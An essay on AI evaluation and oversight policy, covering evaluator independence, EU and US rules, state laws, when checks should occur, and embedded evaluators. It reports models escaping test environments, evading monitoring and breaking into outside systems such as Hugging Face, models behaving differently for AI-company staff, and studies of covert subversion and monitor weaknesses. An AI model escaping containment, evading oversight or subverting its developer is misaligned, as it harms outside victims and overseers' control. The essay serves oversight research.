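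Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem entirely. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power." SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra fits his description. SecureBio cut back its assessment to fit the five business days it had agreed to, but was given four days to do the work.

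With only a few dozen organisations worldwide, the field is also too small to separate evaluators strictly from AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. A rule against any past connection might leave nobody qualified to do the tests. Disclosure is more realistic, provided it comes before readers rely on the results. After contributors and researchers raised concerns, Epoch AI conceded that it had not been clear enough about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Its contract did allow it to test any model and publish the scores, and outsiders could later use the held-out questions to check for an unfair advantage.

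Philanthropy avoids the conflict. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, for example, supported Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* set of open problems. But Koivula and Tlaie consider such money too unpredictable and scarce to support the whole field. They propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. By their figures, each company would pay between $10 million and $50 million, so even the smallest contribution would match CAISSI's budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to move on to evaluating another company after a set period.

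I think the best part of the plan is taking the choice of evaluator away from the tested company, because the evaluator then doesn't have to please that company to win its next contract. The formula is less convincing, because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending of its own and owe almost nothing. If contributions are voluntary, each company can again leave the others to pay. A compulsory levy would fix that, but it needs a law and someone to decide which companies must pay.

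Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that pass credible outside assessments. Unlike in the two-company example, each company would then have a reward for its own tests. But they admit that global, systemic risks are hard to insure.

A fund or levy also covers only the smaller part of a large developer's costs. In the two-company example, it would pay the $4 million for testing but leave each company with the $36 million cost of waiting. Each company's own test is worth only $30 million to it, so it would still gain $6 million by skipping the test. If a rule made both companies wait, neither could gain by skipping, and waiting would also cost them less because customers could not go to a rival that had released its model sooner.

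## What do current laws and agreements require before release?

None of the main laws and agreements in the EU and the United States makes every developer wait to release a model. Some require tests before release, others make them voluntary, and nearly all let the developer decide which results are good enough.

### The EU's stand-in for a standard

The EU's AI Act has the strictest duties. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so they find out that the duties apply long before they know what the model can do. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold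 or of learning that it will.

Developers don't know which standardised protocols to use, because no harmonised standard covers these duties and the Commission has not asked CEN and CENELEC to write one. Until a standard exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

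The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began on 2 August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, was among the first new models subject to those duties. METR had received access to GPT-5 for testing on 10 July, the day the final code came out. The delay probably did little damage, because developers had been reading drafts since the previous November and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. But a developer that wanted to follow the final text had to adjust to it during testing.

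The code specifies when to test more precisely than which tests to run. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before they place a model on the EU market. During development they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or when a new group of users gets access. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. If they act in good faith and submit an interim report on time, they get another 15 business days to submit the full one, so the AI Office may not receive the full report until three weeks after customers start using the model.

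Each signatory sets its own thresholds. It must define measurable levels of risk, say which it accepts, and go ahead only if the model stays within them. One company could set its limit at 50% on a chemistry test and another at 80% on a different test, and both could comply. The AI Office can check whether a company kept to its limit much more easily than it can show that the limit was wrong.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it will usually act after people are already using the model.

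### Thirty days before what?

The main federal instrument in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order mentions only cyber capabilities for this threshold, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at chemical weapons work would not qualify under its terms.

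News reports and the order differ on when the government's access ends. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that developers have up to 30 days to submit models before their public release. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the models to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government therefore gets the models before these partners, who may get them well before the public.

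In the earlier invented example, the developer gives twenty partner companies access on 20 April and releases its model to the public on 15 May. Under the order, government access could begin on 21 March, 30 days before the partners' access. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government access would begin on 15 April, five days before the partners received the model.

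The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that gives officials three days still complies. Even the full thirty days is shorter than the five weeks for set-up and testing in the earlier countdown. Officials who started on 21 March would finish on 25 April, five days after the partners received the model, and the developer would have to make any repairs while the partners were using it. This may be acceptable if there are few partners and they mainly use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, which is roughly the situation the order was written for. It would be a poor arrangement for a model that might break out of its test environment.

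An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final version had a 30-day window. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a still earlier draft would have made the reviews mandatory.

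A 90-day window would have left plenty of time for repairs. But the invented developer finishes training on 1 March, so a full 90 days with the finished model would have kept the partners waiting until 30 May, 40 days longer than planned. Some of the work can start sooner. The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development will count as covered, which could at least settle that question before the 30 days begin.

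### What companies learned on 4 August

Semafor reported on 4 August, the day officials briefed the companies, that a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before then, although Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had earlier given feedback on a draft. Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

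Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people at the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, which customers can use but not download, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

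This exclusion is awkward because a developer can't recall an open model. If only one kind of model could be reviewed before release, there is a good argument for choosing open models. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for them. That doesn't explain why American companies with open models should have no equivalent review to opt into.

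OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it." OpenAI began the release on 3 September. If officials used the full 30-day period under the new framework, they started on 4 August, the day of the briefing. OpenAI can hardly have planned the model with the finished framework in mind.

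The government also tests models under separate agreements with the centre now called CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI signed in May 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The order adds a formal role for the NSA, which has far more experience of hacking than a standards institute but keeps far more of its work secret.

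### Can a developer refuse?

The order sets no penalty for not participating, and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

But the government can put pressure on a developer in other ways. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect sweeping export controls. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei realised the controls meant taking Anthropic's newest models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Amazon had warned of a security problem with the models, but cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration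 that other leading models had the same problem. The shutdown lasted nineteen days (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release.

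The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is strongly critical of Trump, argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly refuse. This is persuasive for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the preview at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news". The argument is weaker for the framework, because both episodes came before it was finished, and officials gave a security reason for acting against Anthropic. Neither case shows what would happen to a developer that turned down a review today.

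The timing was very bad for Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials judged finished models, one of them already on sale, and neither company had a published threshold to test against beforehand. A mandatory licence with a known standard might have been stricter, but the companies could have planned for it.

### Should the public see the standard?

There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. Secrecy prevents contamination, and it also protects people if a realistic test involves weaknesses in software they still use. A developer may also tell officials more about its model if it trusts them to keep the information secret. De Mooy wants much more openness but accepts that some of the technical detail should stay classified.

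Keeping a threshold secret can also make it harder to evade. De Mooy cites limits on training compute, which a developer can avoid by staying just below the limit and then improving the model with cheap further training. If developers knew the exact score that triggered a review, some might find a way to release a model that scores just below it.

However, only some developers can see the standard under the current arrangement. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies left out of the briefing won't opt in because they know too little about the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a worry that customers will come to prefer government-approved closed models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that a coalition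 of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

The disadvantage for small companies is probably modest for now, since few of them build closed frontier models. It would matter most to a company about to catch up with established rivals. Those rivals could have planned their launches around the review for months, while the newcomer might not learn the review's requirements until it had a finished model and investors waiting.

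Outsiders also can't check a secret standard for mistakes or see whether officials changed it to suit a particular company. Suspicion about such changes is understandable because the government is in a legal dispute with Anthropic, whose models it reviews. The Defense Department has labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic has sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that government influence over early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

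Outsiders also cannot confirm that officials fixed a secret standard before they saw a model's results. Officials could partly solve this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the standard on the day they finish it. The fingerprint is a short code that would reveal nothing about the contents, but an inspector who later saw the standard could use it to check that nobody had altered the text.

De Mooy suggests modelling AI review on export controls for encryption and computer hardware. For decades the US government published the technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, De Mooy would have the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of the review and yearly figures on the outcomes. If the review did not finish in time, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked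 a specific legal power to stop it.

Most of this seems right, since companies outside the briefing need to know the time limit as much as those inside. But the comparison with encryption works less well for the threshold. A manufacturer chooses the length of an encryption key before building anything, whereas an AI developer has to test its model to find out how well it can hack. A published threshold would help only if developers could estimate their score, so the government would also need to offer a practice test with different questions from the classified one.

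### An auditor by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Its deadlines came later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. They are also to announce by then a process for controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

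The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. This could be useful, because an auditor who must later check a rule is quite likely to notice if it is too vague to check. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will then be judging companies against its own work. If it stays out of the drafting, it will have little to audit in January except the companies' existing policies. Since the standards are internal, the six companies may also have six different sets. An auditor could confirm that each company followed its own rules, but customers would still not know which company had the best ones.

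None of these dates depends on a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the signing and six weeks before the auditor's deadline without breaking the agreement. Fixed dates do, however, make companies prepare even if they have no launch planned. They also cover models that a company uses only internally, if its auditor chooses to look at them. The Accord has no legal penalty, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

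### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they take national and international standards into account. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

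Under SB 53, a company can publish the report on launch day. This deadline encourages the company to finish its assessment in time, but gives outsiders no chance to object before customers have the model. The company also writes most of the standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this arrangement as a deliberate response to the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The law lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. Future lawmakers can then write better rules because they will know more about what works.

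This seems a sensible way to begin when nobody knows the right test, but it gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because they can break the law by failing to follow them. A company that promises to run five named tests before every release has five ways to be in breach, far more than if it promises only to "test appropriately". The state would need to require some detail, and Ziosi lists how much to require among the choices that California still faces.

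The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a new model brought in $30 million of extra revenue a week, so the fine would equal less than six hours of that revenue. For a company of that size, the law has to work mainly through publicity and the risk that the company's reports will appear in later lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law sets no common test or pass mark, so the developer's own framework again serves as the standard.

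Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly outside audits from 2028. Models released in 2026 and 2027 will have been on sale for some time before the first audit, and because developers release new models every few months, each later audit will cover several that are already out. A yearly audit is better suited to checking how a developer works than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Companies also need the audit criteria before 2028 so that they can keep the right records.

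Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors, though neither passed that year. Under SB 813 as introduced, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. These organisations would have written the criteria, subject to the state's approval of their plans, and could have updated a test much faster than a legislature can. But developers could have chosen between them, so an organisation with lenient criteria might have attracted the most customers.

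AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and given people a way to report misconduct. It covered who may audit and how auditors should behave, but left the technical criteria to others. Rules about auditors can be ready years before anyone agrees on technical criteria, such as the right chemistry test, because an auditor's conflicts of interest don't depend on the model being audited.

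State laws could also change for reasons unrelated to their content. A federal order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies therefore have to prepare for duties in three states that may not all survive.

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for the instruments with duties or deadlines up to the end of January 2027.

| Instrument | What the developer does | Timing relative to release | Standard, and whether it exists | Consequence of non-compliance |
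|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluates the model and reduces systemic risks | No date in the article | "Standardised protocols"; no harmonised standard yet | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Completes a full risk assessment and reports to the AI Office | Assessment before release; full report up to 15 business days after it | The code, since July 2025; developers set their own thresholds | The developer must show in another way that it meets the Act |
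| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | May give the government access for up to 30 days | Before release to trusted partners | Framework complete since August 2026 but unpublished; benchmark classified | None in the order; officials have used export controls separately |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Hires an auditor, sets internal standards and arranges a board review | None; deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 | No legal penalty |
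| California, SB 53 | Publishes a risk framework and a report on each new model | Report before or at deployment | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publishes its approach to severe risks and reports incidents | Duties start on 1 January 2027; incident reports within 72 hours | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

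## Should checks follow releases, internal use or the calendar?

Most of these rules apply around a model's release. This is a convenient time for a check because developers already test each new model and write a system card for it. But California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, thinks this convenience has a serious drawback. Developers are usually rushing to launch and already have a lot of other launch work to do. If a new requirement can block the launch, staff will meet it on time, even if they have to do the work badly. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra suggest that he is right about the hurry.

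Greenblatt also expects most of the danger to come from models used inside the company, often well before launch. A rule that applies only at release can give the impression that everything before release is safe, and he suspects that even people who know better would start to act as if it were.

Checks tied to release miss models that a company never releases. Greenblatt thinks this matters most if those models are far better than the company's products, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 pace. A strict release rule might also encourage secrecy, because a company could avoid it by not releasing the model.

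Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter or, failing that, within a month or so of each release. The reports would also cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than anything on sale and staff had used it for longer than a set period. Companies could delay some information for a few months to avoid announcing their next product.

A check before internal use would come even earlier, but Greenblatt opposes it for now because it would make the rush worse and would be hard to define as training and internal use become harder to separate. Companies would also resist disclosing models they had not announced.

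The drawback of quarterly reports is that people have to judge a new model partly by evidence about an older one. Greenblatt accepts this if progress is fairly slow and continuous, and if safeguards have a buffer, meaning that they would be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months or so.

The buffer is shorter than it seems because the evidence ages between reports. Suppose a company takes a month to write each report. The report it publishes on 30 April describes the situation at the end of March and remains the latest public evidence until 30 July, when its information is four months old. If the July report is alarming, the company has two months of its buffer left to strengthen its safeguards.

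### Was progress slow and continuous in 2026?

In biology, an earlier model's results were a roughly adequate guide to a later model's abilities, judging by the small gain between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on SecureBio's virology test. They were not in hacking. GPT-6 Astra, released only eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available, passed AISI's Zero Energy test, which Sol had failed on every attempt.

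Part of that jump may come from the length of the task. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it completes about 61%. So the underlying skill can improve smoothly while the result changes from almost certain failure to frequent success.

This means that testers who record the success rate for each step might see the danger coming, although the jump still matters because completed break-ins harm victims. A buffer based only on completed attacks would have given OpenAI almost no warning from GPT-5.6 Sol.

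The six-month buffer may also have to cover more progress in future. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, safeguards with that buffer have to cope with tasks 1.8 times as long, rising to eight times as long if it doubles every two months. Greenblatt himself says that reports would need to come more often if AI greatly sped up AI research, and that a six-month buffer might then be unachievable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic is using AI to speed up model development significantly, so such a speed-up is no longer a remote possibility.

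### Break-ins during testing

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal models that had escaped a closed test environment and evaded the company's monitoring. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, which touched four accounts on four outside services.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking-test runs that summer and found three cases in which models had reached real organisations' systems. Two of the organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, reported in August, in which a model under test at Meta compromised another company's systems.

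There may have been many more such incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The 80 incidents may not all have harmed outsiders.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model just before launch could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Outside testers who only send questions to a model can't see the monitoring or the procedures.

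Some of the harm came from faulty tests. In a separate case, the evaluation company Irregular was testing an OpenAI model in an environment that should have been closed but could reach the internet. The model attacked a real website, which it treated as part of the exercise. Irregular later found that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed came from a single issue in one test scenario.

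Earlier testing can therefore cause harm if the environment is unsafe. The rules for containing a model have to be final before anyone runs the first hacking test on a training snapshot, even if the rest of the protocol can wait. Developers also have a financial reason to contain models properly. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

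### Four triggers and one escape

The invented developer from earlier finishes training on 1 March, gives its engineers the model on 10 March and releases it to the public on 15 May. Suppose training began on 1 December, and a snapshot of the model escaped during testing on 5 February and broke into another company's system. The developer also publishes a quarterly report a month after each quarter ends. The table shows what a check could achieve under each of four triggers.

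| Trigger | Date in the example | What the check can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training continues | 15 January, halfway through | Weak containment and monitoring, before the escape | Skills the model gains later in training; faults in safeguards added afterwards |
| Before internal use | 10 March | Dangerous skills and behaviour in the finished model, before staff give it real work | The February escape; ways round the public version's safeguards |
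| Before public release | 15 May | Weak refusals and other openings for misuse by customers | The escape; nine weeks of internal use; models never released |
| Fixed intervals | About 31 January and 30 April | Weak monitoring or security across the company, including for unreleased models | Problems that appear and do harm between reports |

OpenAI proposed a check of the first kind in September 2026, when it suggested safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In the example, the developer would have to argue on 15 January that its test environment could contain the model it expected to have in February. The argument depends on a forecast, so it can fail for the same reason as Greenblatt's buffer. The developer would also still be under pressure to finish quickly, because every day of waiting delays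 an expensive training run.

A full check before internal use would be slow. The earlier countdown took eight weeks from set-up to decision, so a developer that started on 1 March could not let its engineers use the model until 26 April, 47 days later than planned. It could save time by testing snapshots, but then it would have to show that the finished model was similar enough to them.

The developer might also dispute what counts as internal use. Charnock and colleagues include internal testing in their definition, which would require the check before the February test. If the rule covered only ordinary work by staff, the check would come more than a month after the escape. A rule triggered by internal use therefore needs to define the term before the check's questions are set.

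Public release should remain a trigger for checks, even though it missed the escape, because some misuse becomes serious only once many people have the model.

Anthropic's Risk Reports follow the calendar. In the example, the January report would describe the company's monitoring before the new model was ready, and a reader might notice that nobody was watching the test environment. But if engineers had started using the model on 1 April instead of 10 March, the model would not have appeared in a report until 30 July, 11 weeks after customers got it. Fixed dates help the people who write the criteria, because the deadline doesn't move when a developer brings its launch forward.

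### Auditing the company

A quarterly check has to examine something that lasts longer than one model, as most monitoring systems, security rules and decision-making procedures do. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about the entire system from one component. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company leaves a version without refusals on a poorly protected server.

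The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

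In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. Even a very good audit today therefore depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

Checks would have several triggers. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, at set intervals, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Automated tools would track day-to-day changes. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that a monitor covers all of a company's agents would lapse when the company moves some agents to a new system.

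### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

Auditors need access inside the companies to examine internal systems in this way. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment.

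Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what more than 100 signatories considered necessary for credible work:

- Evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose disagreements.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redactions.
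- The company can't retaliate against them, and their funding survives an unflattering report.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that access to people matters most. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

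Some evidence suggests that short visits can avoid this. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But this evidence may not apply to the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because three weeks leaves little time for close friendships to form.

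They suggest borrowing a rule from banking, where some senior American examiners can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. That makes examiners less likely to go easy on a future employer, but doesn't stop them from favouring people they have befriended. Rotating examiners between companies, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, would help with both problems, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

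Models may also behave differently for evaluators who use employee accounts. Krywko describes research by the non-profit Transluce in which models changed their answers depending on who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models were more cautious with staff of AI companies. An embedded evaluator could therefore learn more about the company but get a slightly less accurate picture of how the model treats other users.

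### What would count as passing?

Evaluators also lack agreed criteria. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure evaluators can learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to begin without one. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them and publish the result. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer. OpenAI claims that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

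The four claims are specific enough for Apollo to check. A single logged attempt could disprove the third, but confirming it is much harder. By a standard statistical rule, if reviewers find no cases in *n* randomly chosen runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,000 runs are a rate of one in 47,000. To rule out a rate that high, reviewers would have to check about 141,000 runs and find no cases. This is only a rough guide, because the real cases were not spread randomly.

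Nobody can read that many transcripts by hand. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident left much of its analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who took part, complaining that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Someone therefore still has to decide in advance how many runs to check and how reliable the checking must be. A company that can choose its own claims may also choose easy ones.

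### Since September

On 22 September OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before the findings become public. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that an attacker could use, as long as it has a limit.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The joint group seems to conflict with the Forum's condition on other business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund the work themselves.

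In October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from each organisation took part, and they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't judge how much is missing.

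OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a second assessment would cover monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
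| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, called the arrangements "a far cry" from the company's stated goal of public transparency.

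Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. That seems right, since Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives readers more information than the summer pilot did.

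OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing the four assessments, and 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the next model takes another 75 days, it will come out at the end of January 2027. Apollo's four months will end in mid-March at the earliest, so Apollo's work could affect that release only if OpenAI acted on preliminary findings.

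## How could standards be finished earlier?

Apollo's assessment may miss OpenAI's next release because models change faster than outsiders can assess them. Aircraft makers have the opposite problem, because an airliner takes so long to design that the safety rules may change before it flies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore needs a way to decide which version applies.

### The rules on the day of the application

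*Designation of applicable regulations*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a new design to meet the FAA rules in force on the day the maker applies for approval. An application for a transport aircraft lasts five years and any other lasts three, unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. A maker that runs out of time can either start again under the current rules or meet the rules in force on a later date of its choice, no more than five years (or three) before the FAA approves the design.

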